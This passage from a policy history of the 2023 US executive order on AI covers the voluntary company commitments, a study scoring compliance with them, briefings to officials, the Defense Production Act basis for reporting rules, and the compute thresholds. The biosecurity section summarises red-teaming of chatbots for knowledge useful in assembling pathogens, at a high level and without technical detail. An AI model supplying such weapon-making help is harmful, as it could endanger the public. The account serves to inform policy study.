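Outsiders had also seen the commitments as a step towards government action. Within three days of the announcement, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step "must lead towards future binding regulations". Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), thought the commitments might serve as a framework for later government action.

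Buchanan's account is credible for section 4.2, where the lists of risks support it, and for parts of sections 4.1 and 4.5. It explains much less of the rest of the order, which covers landlords' software, visas for engineers and AI officers in federal agencies, because the July text has no rules on these subjects. The timing also only partly fits the phrase "built on", since officials were promising executive orders in June and were drafting one by the day the first seven companies signed. They may well have asked the companies to promise in July some of what they already hoped to require in the autumn.

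The less flattering interpretation is that the companies set the terms, because officials asked the developers of the most powerful models what rules should apply to them and then wrote down what those developers might accept. The July commitments could hardly include anything that one of the seven companies firmly refused. They exempted every model already on sale and contained nothing on copyright, legal liability or licences. If the drafters of the order started from the commitments, those omissions could have carried over without anyone having to argue for them.

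The order shows some signs of the companies' influence. It has no licensing system for the largest models, and section 5.2(c) leaves copyright to a later set of recommendations. But the drafters had independent reasons for both choices, since licensing would have needed a statute and the Copyright Office had not finished its study. The drafters also asked for information the companies had not promised to provide, including details of planned training runs and the location of large computing clusters. The companies clearly influenced how officials described the risks and which tests they asked about, but there is much less evidence that they decided how far the government would go.

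### Why officials went beyond promises

The commitments carried no penalty. According to the Politico profile, critics called them toothless, and officials replied that they were what was possible in a month. This is a reasonable defence of starting with promises, because the White House needed no new law or regulation to announce them, and the alternative in the summer of 2023 was probably several more months with nothing. It is a weaker defence of the text, because the companies and officials had spent eleven weeks on it and reopened it for the September group.

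In June one of the officials told Diamond that the government would use "appropriate methods to ensure companies live up to these commitments". When the seven companies signed a month later, NPR reported, in a story carried by WFDD as *White House and big tech companies release commitments managing AI*, that there was no exact outline of how the White House could hold them accountable. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Inflection, one of the signatories, called the result a "small but positive first step", as quoted in VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*.

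On enforcement, Buchanan argued that the public could hold the companies to their commitments. He said the companies had made them to the public as well as to the President, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had since published lengthy reports on their tests, which anyone could read, whenever they released a major system.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later made the fullest check of that argument in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies: the fifteen signatories of 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the cases, and the whole team settled the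 rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had had only five months. The results differed widely between promises:

- **Testing:** seven companies showed that they had done internal red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered every listed risk.
- **Sharing information with the government:** the same two companies were the only ones to score, because they had signed agreements giving the government's AI Safety Institute access to their models.
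- **Public reports:** all sixteen described what their models could do, which is also good marketing, but only five published safety evaluations.
- **Labelling:** the average was 92%, but this is inflated by companies that make no audio or image models and scored automatically. Among the eight that do make them, it was 84%.
- **Model weights:** most companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, and their figures show why. Palantir counts as zero in the lower average and has full marks in the higher one.

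These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can be quite different from what they did. Only the commitment on public reports required them to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to detail how they guard their model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe an earlier inquiry, by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review in 2024, that relied on the companies' own answers. It found a similar pattern, with progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less evidence of information sharing.

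The uncertainty bears more on the drafters' choice than the average does. Seventeen months after the first companies signed, public documents still did not show whether most of them protected their model weights. Section 4.2 let officials ask the companies directly, and the companies did not have to publish their answers. The drafters could not have known these scores in 2023, but they knew they had created no system for monitoring the promises, which Wang and colleagues identify as the main flaw in the design.

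The scores also give some support to the view that the commitments suited the leading developers. The July signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the promises fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, part of the compliance was work the companies would have done anyway. The study cannot separate that work from the effects of the promises or of the order itself, which was in force for most of the period studied.

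The White House did not treat the order as a replacement for the commitments. When Apple joined the commitments nine months after Biden signed the order, officials called them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 did not cancel the commitments, since they had never depended on it.

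## What officials heard from AI companies, scientists and critics

While Reed's office was negotiating the companies' commitments, officials also heard from scientists, campaigners and the companies' own experts about what AI might do. Journalists later presented some of these meetings as turning points, though any meeting held before October 2023 can look like one in hindsight. A briefing therefore counts as an influence on the order only if the drafters heard it before they settled the text, the order contains something that resembles what the speakers presented, and a participant says the briefing made a difference.

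Each of these is weak evidence on its own. Officials and their visitors were following the same news about ChatGPT, and participants can overestimate a meeting's influence, particularly if they did most of the talking. A briefing that fails the test may still have mattered, because the test can't detect influence that nobody has discussed in public.

| Date in 2023 | Who spoke | Who heard them | Closest part of the order |
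|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Center for Humane Technology | Reed | 4.5, labelling AI-made content |
| April | Rocco Casagrande, biosecurity consultant | White House officials | 4.4, biological threats |
| 19 May | Researchers from Google DeepMind, Stanford and Caltech | The President's science advisers | 5.2, AI in research |
| 20 June | Eight researchers, critics and educators | Biden | No single section |
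| By late July | Anthropic | Unnamed federal officials | 4.1 and 4.2, testing and reporting |
| 27 September | The President's science advisers | Biden | 5.2, AI in research |

### Casagrande's box

In April 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small black box into a secure building next to the White House to brief officials on how AI could help people make dangerous viruses. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024). A chatbot had supplied the recipe. The notes to a Bloomberg podcast episode, *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, give the date of the briefing and report that it alarmed White House officials and alerted them to the danger.

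Casagrande ran Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm. He told a Senate forum in December 2023 that Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had approached the firm to red-team its models (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, 2023). The firm had been working with AI developers since February. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that Anthropic commissioned more than 150 hours of testing.

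The box probably had a different origin. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said he had asked ChatGPT in 2023 to help him assemble a deadly pathogen. He put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed them in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks. The newspaper did not name the colleague, but the details match so closely that this was very likely Casagrande's box. If so, Anthropic had paid for tests that informed Casagrande's views, but the recipe came from ChatGPT, made by its rival OpenAI. Neither account says that Anthropic arranged the briefing.

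Casagrande gave the best public description of the tests. His staff, with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote several dozen questions about knowledge that a would-be attacker might lack. They asked each question at least ten times because a chatbot's answer can change from one attempt to the next. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time.

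The testers then asked more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, of versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse. Based on this, Casagrande argued that he would probably have called the risk low a year earlier, and that a year later there might be models that could really help an attacker.

These tests measured what a model could tell someone, which is only part of what an attacker needs. Casagrande acknowledged that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment to show whether chatbots helped more than ordinary internet searches. In a small trial that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran with Gryphon's help, teams wrote plans for an attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Casagrande reported that the chatbot teams did better on the operational parts of their plans but not on the science. The results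 RAND published in January 2024 showed no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were.

Other specialists thought the danger was overstated. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes, told Semafor that biology depends heavily on skills learned hands-on in a laboratory, because the raw material is so fragile. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that nobody can predict how a new pathogen will behave in a population. There is no sign that officials heard these objections alongside the briefing, though they may have heard them elsewhere.

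### How far the box explains section 4.4

In section 4.4, the drafters called for both research on the threat and a practical safeguard. They gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how AI might help counter such threats. They also told the Pentagon to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies. Officials would have had less reason to order these two inquiries if they had already considered the threat proven.

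The safeguard was gene-synthesis screening. Laboratories can order DNA from companies that build it to a specified sequence. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. The drafters gave the White House science office 180 days to write a screening framework. Within another 180 days, agencies that funded life-science research had to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework.

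This approach relied on the government's spending power because there was no statute. A supplier that ignored the framework could therefore still sell to customers that received no federal money.

The content fits the briefing. A chatbot can describe a virus, but someone still has to obtain the physical pieces, and a box of test tubes illustrates that better than a slide could. Raj Panjabi, the White House's top biosecurity official in 2023, has since given the same reasoning in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026). He wrote that DNA suppliers are among the places "where a digital capability becomes a physical one" and that screening there should expand. He was arguing about current policy, not recalling how the order came about.

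The timing also fits, because work on the order began around April. But no official is known to have said publicly that the briefing led to section 4.4, and Casagrande did not mention it in his statement to the Senate forum five weeks after Biden signed the order. The podcast producers' line about waking officials up is a journalist's summary of the officials' mood and does not address the order's text.

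Another good explanation is that biosecurity specialists had already wanted tighter DNA screening for years before ChatGPT existed. Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* traced the rules to scientists and research institutes worried about a loosely regulated DNA industry. In 2017, for example, researchers revealed that they had rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. Esvelt had also long warned lawmakers about synthetic biology. The box may therefore have been a new argument for an existing proposal, and the briefing's most likely effect was to help get that proposal into an order about AI. The briefing is much weaker evidence that Casagrande or Esvelt shaped what the rules said.

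### What the AI companies told officials directly

Anthropic also briefed officials. On 25 July, its chief executive told a Senate subcommittee that the company had spent six months studying the misuse of biology with outside experts. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) says the company had recently shown the results to a number of federal officials and private researchers, all of whom found them "disquieting". He did not name them or their agencies. He said current models could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a weapon, but only "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that models could fill in all of them within two or three years if progress continued.

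Amodei's remedies had little to do with DNA suppliers. He wanted three things:

- strict cybersecurity standards for companies that store powerful models, along with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment
- compulsory safety tests that a model would have to pass before release
- more money for research on measuring AI, with NIST overseeing the testing

The drafters included reporting duties and NIST guidelines but no security standard, pass mark or new funding. Sections 4.1 and 4.2 of the order resemble these proposals, but section 4.4 does not, and the July commitments are a closer source even for 4.1 and 4.2.

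Amodei's account is weaker evidence than an official's own would be, because he was describing other people's reactions to his own company's findings. People worried about AI and biology also often cited the danger as a reason for caution about models that anyone can download, which Anthropic does not offer. The findings could still be right, and publicising them did little to advertise Anthropic's product.

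OpenAI's best-documented contacts with the White House were Altman's visit with the other chief executives on 4 May and the talks on the commitments. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke to the President's science advisers later in May. It is harder to show that academic safety researchers spoke to the White House. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent professors who had warned about losing control of advanced AI, testified alongside Amodei in July, but to the Senate.

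### Reed's visitors and Biden's guests

In spring 2023, Reed invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology to the White House. Reed had helped set up the centre, a non-profit critical of social media, in 2018, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. The visitors said that social media companies had long used AI to manipulate people's attention. They also said that new tools would soon be able to exploit flaws in computer code instantly and imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. An anonymous participant recalled Tristan Harris saying that society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media.

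Of all the briefings, this one comes closest to passing the test. It took place early enough, and Reed said on the record that it strengthened his belief that AI would fundamentally disrupt American life. He said the country had to prepare for AI's effect on "our ability to tell what's real and what's not". Section 4.5 of the order, on labelling AI-made content, addresses the same problem. On the day of the signing, Reed told Boak and O'Brien that Biden had seen and heard "terrifying" voice cloning that needed only three seconds of someone's voice. Reed's visitors had used the same figure, but Microsoft researchers had published it in January.

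But Reed said that the meeting hardened a belief he already held, and he did not attribute section 4.5 to it. He had worried about social media for years, and he had chosen guests who shared that worry. Biden had his own reasons to be concerned about fakes. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and he feared that scammers would phone older people in the voices of their relatives. The meeting probably strengthened Reed's determination to act on fakes, but the companies' promise to label AI-made images and audio is a better explanation for the form of section 4.5.

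Tristan Harris got a second hearing on 20 June, when Biden met outside experts at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco. Officials wanted a view from outside the industry, as Diamond reported. The White House gave reporters the guest list, which appears in Gangitano (2023), in *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023*:

- **Tristan Harris**, Center for Humane Technology
- **Jim Steyer**, Common Sense Media
- **Joy Buolamwini**, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI
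- **Rob Reich**, a political scientist at Stanford
- **Fei-Fei Li**, a leader of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI
- **Oren Etzioni**, former head of the Allen Institute for AI
- **Jennifer Doudna**, a Berkeley chemist and Nobel laureate
- **Sal Khan**, founder of the online school Khan Academy

Prabhakar and Governor Gavin Newsom of California also attended. Two of the eight guests, Tristan Harris and Steyer, led groups that Reed had worked with before he joined the administration. The guests included people worried about discrimination, children, democracy and the pace of the technology, and some who were mainly enthusiastic about it. None was best known for research on how to keep advanced AI under human control.

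Biden spoke for about four minutes while the press was in the room. He mentioned privacy, bias, disinformation and the need to make sure AI systems are safe before release, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks* (2023). He then told his guests that he had "a lot to learn" and asked the reporters to leave.

The meeting seems to have overrun. Biden was due to leave the city by helicopter at 2.30, but Gangitano recorded his motorcade leaving the hotel at 2.50. That supports Boak and O'Brien's report that Biden told his guests in the hotel ballroom, "Take as long as you need."

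The meeting is better evidence of Biden's interest in AI than of anyone's influence on the order's text. Little is known about what the guests said after the press left, which limits the test. The timing fits, but a conversation on so many subjects would resemble some part of almost any order on AI. Biden's opening list also shows that officials had the main subjects in mind before the guests spoke.

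### The science advisers

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel of experts from outside the federal government, with 28 members in 2023. On 19 May that year, it held a public session in San Diego on how AI could help science and what it might do to society. PCAST's *Agenda* (2023) listed Hassabis, Li and Anima Anandkumar, who worked at both Caltech and the chipmaker Nvidia, as speaking by video. COSSA's *PCAST Discusses AI Implications* reported that Li stressed that AI should help people in their work, not replace them. Speakers also called for ethical guidelines and openness about how companies develop AI.

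That month the council set up a working group on generative AI, led by the physicist Laura Greene and the mathematician Terence Tao. Its other members included Bill Dally of Nvidia and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, so industry was represented here too. The first subject in the group's call for public comments, quoted in *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input*, was how to detect and counter AI-made disinformation and "deepfakes" without sacrificing free speech.

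Section 4.5 addresses some of the same topics, and the working group started early enough to contribute. However, nobody involved is known to have said that its advice reached the drafters, and Reed's office was negotiating with the companies about labels at the same time. The group may have influenced the order through Prabhakar, who worked closely with the council, but that is a guess.

The council's main report on AI came too late to inform the order, which had itself requested the report. Section 5.2(h) told the council to report within 180 days on how AI could help research into major social and global problems. The cover of the accompanying slides, PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), is dated 23 April 2023, which would place the report before the order, but the year is a misprint for 2024.

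The council met with Biden in person. Boak and O'Brien counted two council meetings that focused on AI. They also wrote that Biden listened to a Nobel Prize-winning physicist describe how AI could help explain the origins of the universe, and saw another scientist use it to model extreme weather. These talks may have encouraged the order's passages on science and climate, although the companies had already promised in July to develop AI for such purposes.

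The order was well advanced by the time Biden met the council on 27 September. He promised executive action that autumn, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden Before Meeting with the President’s Council of Advisors* (2023). He said he had met 10 or 12 major figures in AI and found "vast differences" among them over its potential and dangers.

### Present harms and future catastrophe

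Those differences had become a dispute over what the government should do first. One side wanted officials to deal with harms already happening, such as software that unfairly screens out job applicants, while the other wanted them to prevent disasters that more powerful models might cause. Officials had limited time and political attention, so each side had reason to fear that the other's concerns would take priority.

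Alexandra Reeve Givens led the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit group with ties to the industry. In late summer she told Politico that she and her allies were working to keep the White House focused on the present harms of algorithmic bias, even as generative AI changed the debate. Civil-rights groups were pressing for the same thing. The evidence supported them in that people had already lost opportunities because of faulty software, whereas nobody had used a chatbot to cause an epidemic.

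Amodei argued that AI models were improving so fast that a policy dealing only with existing systems would be out of date by the time it took effect. He divided the dangers into short-term ones such as bias and privacy, medium-term ones such as biological attacks, and the long-term possibility that AI might threaten humanity. He took the long-term danger seriously but thought it was too abstract for policymakers to tackle directly, so he asked senators to concentrate on the next two or three years. That focus probably made his case easier for officials to accept, because they already had departments and budgets for countering biological weapons.

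At a Cabinet meeting that summer, members tried out ChatGPT and one asked it to make a bioweapon, but it couldn't, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*. Reed said the White House worried about home-made bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do".

Reed refused to choose between AI's present and future harms. "My job is to lose sleep over both," he said, adding that he thought the President also believed both sides were right. Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights under Reed's guidance, recalled that Reed was particularly committed to stopping algorithms from worsening discrimination, so he was not just being diplomatic. Addressing both kinds of harm was also practical, since the housing department could write guidance for landlords while the Commerce Department collected test results.

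Givens said she was "thrilled" with the order's attention to current problems. But Politico, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden’s New AI Order* (2023), suggested that the White House had used the order's vast scale to hide the tension between the factions rather than resolve it.

The order included both sets of concerns but treated them unequally. Boak and O'Brien reported that, according to an official who previewed the order for reporters, the safety and security tasks had the earliest deadlines. That part of the order also contained the new reporting duties for AI developers, while much of the civil-rights work consisted of guidance and studies. This was partly because discrimination in housing and hiring was already illegal, but no rule required a company to tell the government about a dangerous model.

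Reed's answer also left out people who thought both camps were exaggerating. Rob Atkinson, who had worked closely with Reed in the 1990s and now ran a technology-friendly research institute, said the country was in "a tech panic cycle" and that the White House should have been the voice of caution.

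## Writing the reporting rules for the largest models

Section 4.2 placed duties on private companies. To write it, the drafters had to describe the models that worried them, devise a test that a developer could apply before spending tens of millions of dollars on training, and find a law that let the government demand information.

### What the Defense Production Act allowed

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, after the Korean War broke out, so that the President could direct private industry towards defence needs. It has renewed the Act 53 times, according to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to its clients. Three of the seven original titles are still in force, and LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from a legal research institute, explains what they do:

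- Title I lets the President put government contracts ahead of a company's other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities.
- Title III pays for new production through subsidies, loans and purchases.
- Title VII includes the power to collect information.

The drafters cited the Act without naming a provision. LawAI concluded that they were relying mainly on section 705, and the Commerce Department later confirmed this. Section 705 lets the President obtain reports and records from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to carry out the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had long used this power to survey industries, and had last surveyed AI in 1994. The drafters could therefore give the job to an office that already had survey procedures and confidentiality rules, which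 probably made a 90-day deadline look realistic.

A ban would have needed much more legal authority than the reporting rules. Section 705 only lets the president ask companies for information. Presidents can give companies orders under Title I, but they have used it to get things made and delivered. LawAI describes how a president might stretch Title I into a partial licensing system, by allocating scarce chips only to developers that met safety rules or by ordering the others to prioritize different work. It calls this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used the power over contracts to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to stop companies from making things.

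Buchanan, who worked in the White House, described the same limit when he told the Washington AI Network that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop" and that the government had no authority to require more secure AI systems. That lack of authority would explain why the drafters set no minimum standard for security. Companies still could not ignore the questions, because the Act carries criminal penalties (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

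### Objections to the 1950 law

Republicans were attacking Biden's use of the Defense Production Act within six weeks. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it inconsistent because he had invoked the Act for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). In Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), Senator Mike Rounds said "There's not a national emergency" on AI.

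Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made the fullest legal case against the reporting rules in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argued that the Defense Production Act exists to increase defence production, whereas section 4.2 would discourage production by adding burdens. He also argued that the Act is an emergency power and there was no emergency, and that the President could not act in place of Congress, which was considering dozens of AI bills.

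The argument that section 705 applies only in emergencies is the weakest. LawAI calls it legally dubious, and the text Commerce relied on does not mention an emergency. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data from companies would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of their owners and workers. He would have had little reason to object if the power applied only in emergencies.

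The argument about Congress depends on what section 705 of the 1950 law covers. If it already gave the President this power, the bills Congress was still debating did not take it away, and if it did not, he lacked authority with or without them. Under the test from the steel seizure case, Biden's authority was strongest only if the reporting duty actually served the law's purposes.

Commerce gave its detailed answer ten months after the signing, in a proposed rule printed in the Federal Register (2024). It said makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were starting to depend on AI models, so the government needed to know:

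- which companies were building the most capable models, and whether it should encourage more production
- whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone
- whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them
- whether adversaries could use them to make weapons

The first three reasons fit a law about defence supply well. The fourth is closer to general public safety, but the Act's definition of "national defense" has grown to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, as Morrison Foerster notes. Commerce's case is therefore reasonable, but the order's drafters wrote of ensuring "safe, reliable, and effective AI" and mentioned national defence only briefly, which left the order open to criticism. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, contrasted the order's use of a Cold War defence law with its concern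 about bias and lost jobs.

LawAI's author thought the main public objections were weak, but still found it unusual that the government was using section 705 aggressively in peacetime. The author also found it unusual that the government wanted reports "on an ongoing basis", since earlier surveys had recorded an industry at a single point in time.

Critics also objected to what companies had to report and questioned whether the government could protect it. Representative Nancy Mace complained that developers would have to tell the government if they were even considering a new system, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The drafters had covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such models because a report after training would come too late to show how the company had protected the process. Mace also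 asked whether Commerce could keep companies' secrets when hackers had got into Raimondo's email. Adam Thierer, a witness from a free-market research institute, said it could not, in an exchange quoted in the R Street Institute's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*. Section 705 generally forbids officials to publish the information they collect, but it does not protect that information from hackers.

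No court settled these questions while the reporting duty was new. LawAI knew of no lawsuit over it by mid-2024, and Trump removed the main reason to bring one when he revoked the order in January 2025.

### Why foreign cloud customers needed another law

Cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet, so a foreign customer could train a model on American chips without importing any, avoiding the export controls that Buchanan had worked on. The drafters wanted cloud companies to report such customers, check the identities of people who bought through foreign resellers, and stop dealing with any reseller that would not report.

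The Defense Production Act might have supported the reports, but telling a company whom it may do business with requires a different power, which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act supplies. Under that law, the President may "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national, after declaring an emergency that comes largely from abroad. The law did not cover an American developer training a model at home, so the drafters needed both laws.

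The drafters relied on the 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks instead of declaring a new one. On the day he signed the order, Biden wrote to the Speaker of the House that he was taking further steps under that emergency. Trump had already extended it to cloud services in an order signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office.

Because the old emergency concerned cyberattacks, the drafters had to limit the new rule to models that could be used in "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until Commerce chose its own test, a model counted if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster above the order's size threshold. The drafters included no lower threshold for biological models. An American company that used 10^24 operations to train a model on genetic sequences would have exceeded the domestic threshold, but a foreign customer doing the same on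 a rented American cluster would not have triggered a report.

Under the know-your-customer rule, resellers would have to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. Commerce proposed the regulation on 29 January 2024, and LawAI reported that it caused much less controversy than the duty on American developers. An opinion piece in the DC Journal complained that the order gave officials no way to block a sale. The reporting requirements themselves gave no such power, but in section 4.2(e) Biden gave Commerce all his powers under the emergency law to carry out these provisions, so officials might have been able to add restrictions later.

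### What made a model "dual-use"

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model has several parts, and a model must satisfy all of them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), a paper on how governments might regulate the most capable models, uses the weather and music examples in this table to show what a definition of foundation models would leave out.

| Part of the definition | What it includes | What it excludes or leaves unclear |
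|---|---|---|
| Trained on broad data | Models trained on text from across the web | Models trained only on weather data |
| Generally uses self-supervision | Most large language models | Very little, since "generally" allows exceptions |
| At least tens of billions of parameters | GPT-3, with 175 billion | Small models, however capable; the exact minimum is unclear |
| Applicable across a wide range of contexts | General chatbots | Models that only generate music |
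| Performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk, or could easily be modified to do so | Models that need only a little extra training to become dangerous | Models with no such ability in reach; "easily" and "serious" have no definition |

The last part of the definition matters most. The drafters included models that could easily be modified to become dangerous, even if they had safeguards. The definition therefore covers a chatbot that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen if a few days of extra training would remove the refusal. The drafters also introduced their three examples of serious risk with "such as", so a model could qualify by posing another serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

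The minimum size is harder to defend because the definition would exclude a five-billion-parameter model that gave expert help with biological weapons. The drafters may have wanted to reassure universities and small firms, but they did not explain the minimum publicly.

A developer also can't apply the last part of the definition until the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues argued that companies and regulators should be able to tell before training whether a rule will apply, but wrote that no rigorous method could predict whether a planned model would have dangerous abilities. Developers do plan the amount of computing in advance, because they have to pay for it. The drafters therefore added numerical tests in section 4.2(b), to apply until Commerce wrote its own.

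The order's numerical thresholds apply to "any model", but the required reports concern dual-use foundation models, which have a separate definition. Morrison Foerster suggested that any model above the thresholds must also meet that definition. That is plausible for a giant language model but not for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, which may not use broad data or be useful in many contexts. In its 2024 proposal, Commerce left biological models to a separate survey.

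### The three thresholds in chips, days and dollars

| Threshold | What it covers | Rough scale in Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in training | Any AI model | 35 million chip-hours, or about $70 million |
| 10^23 operations in training | Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 35,000 chip-hours, or about $70,000 |
| 10^20 operations per second at theoretical top speed | Clusters in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | About 50,000 chips |

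The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts its top speed at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, using 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that some developers had adopted. At that speed, a company would have needed about 50,500 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second. With Nvidia's previous chip, the A100, which ran at 312 trillion operations per second, it would have needed about 320,000.

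Even the H100 figure depends on how the chip's speed is measured. Nvidia's data sheet doubles the speed by assuming "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the calculations. Clark says sparsity generally doesn't help with training. With sparsity, 25,300 chips would reach the threshold, but it would take about 101,000 without it and with the more precise 16-bit numbers that many developers used. The drafters specified neither the precision nor whether sparsity counted, so a company with 40,000 chips could have argued that it was above the threshold or below it.

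Such a cluster would have to run at top speed throughout to finish a 10^26 run in eleven and a half days, but in real training runs chips lose much of their capacity waiting for data. Clark assumes 40% efficiency, which stretches the run to 29 days. A company with 10,000 H100s would be well below the cluster threshold but could complete the same run in about 145 days, so it would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

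Clark prices an H100 at $2 an hour, which puts the run at $69 million, or $104 million after he adds 50% for bugs and failed attempts. Few companies had spent that much on one model. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, and a well-funded university laboratory could reach it at the same prices. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, took about three times as much computing as the biological threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's figure of 3.14 × 10^23 operations. The low threshold suggests that the drafters thought a small biological model could be as dangerous as a very large general one, which fits the concern about pathogens in section 4.4.

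OpenAI had not published how much computing it used to train GPT-4. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, a TIME article (Henshall, 2023), cited an estimate by the research group Epoch of about 2 × 10^25 operations, one-fifth of the threshold. Epoch also found that the computing used to train AI models had doubled every six months for a decade. At that rate, developers would go from GPT-4's level to the threshold in about 14 months.

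The European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25, so by Epoch's estimate GPT-4 was above the European threshold and below the American one. Clark estimated that a 10^25 run cost about $10 million, and he expected the EU to regulate far more companies than it had planned.

### Where 10^26 came from

The order's threshold of 10^26 operations was already in print when the drafters were working. In an appendix to a July 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a regulator could treat any foundation model trained with more than, "for example", 10^26 operations as possibly dangerous. They used the same figure for an exemption, so that small companies and universities could be certain the rules did not apply to them. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more.

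They did not present it as a finding. They wrote that they had no definite recommendation, and offered the number as an illustration of a method that would be simple and objective, and would mostly affect developers rich enough to pay for compliance. They also named two weaknesses:

- As algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing. The paper suggested a threshold that would fall by a formula, much as some sums in American law rise with inflation.
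- Someone could release a model from just below the threshold and another developer could train it further. The paper suggested some minimal rules for releasing models that used up to a hundred times less computing than the threshold.

The drafters included neither remedy, though they gave Commerce the power to change the numbers and ordered a study of openly released weights.

The match with the paper suggests that the drafters borrowed the number but doesn't prove it. RAND also proposed 10^26, and several people could have independently chosen a round number just above existing models. The best evidence of the drafters' reasoning comes from a briefing for outside experts. TIME reported that, according to Paul Scharre, who attended, an official said they had set the threshold to exclude current models but probably cover the next generation of leading ones. This explains why the number is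 higher than GPT-4's but not why it is five times higher, since twice or ten times would also have fit.

The public record doesn't show who chose 10^26, when, or what other figures they considered. Even less is known about the other two numbers. The cluster threshold may follow from the first, since it covers machines that could finish a 10^26 run within weeks. There is no similar explanation for 10^23, the threshold for biological models, and the appendix by Anderljung and colleagues has no separate figure for them.

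### The first reports and the unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House announced that developers now had to report vital information, especially the results of safety tests. Officials did not publish the questions or the answers, and months later LawAI could still find no public details of what companies had to report.

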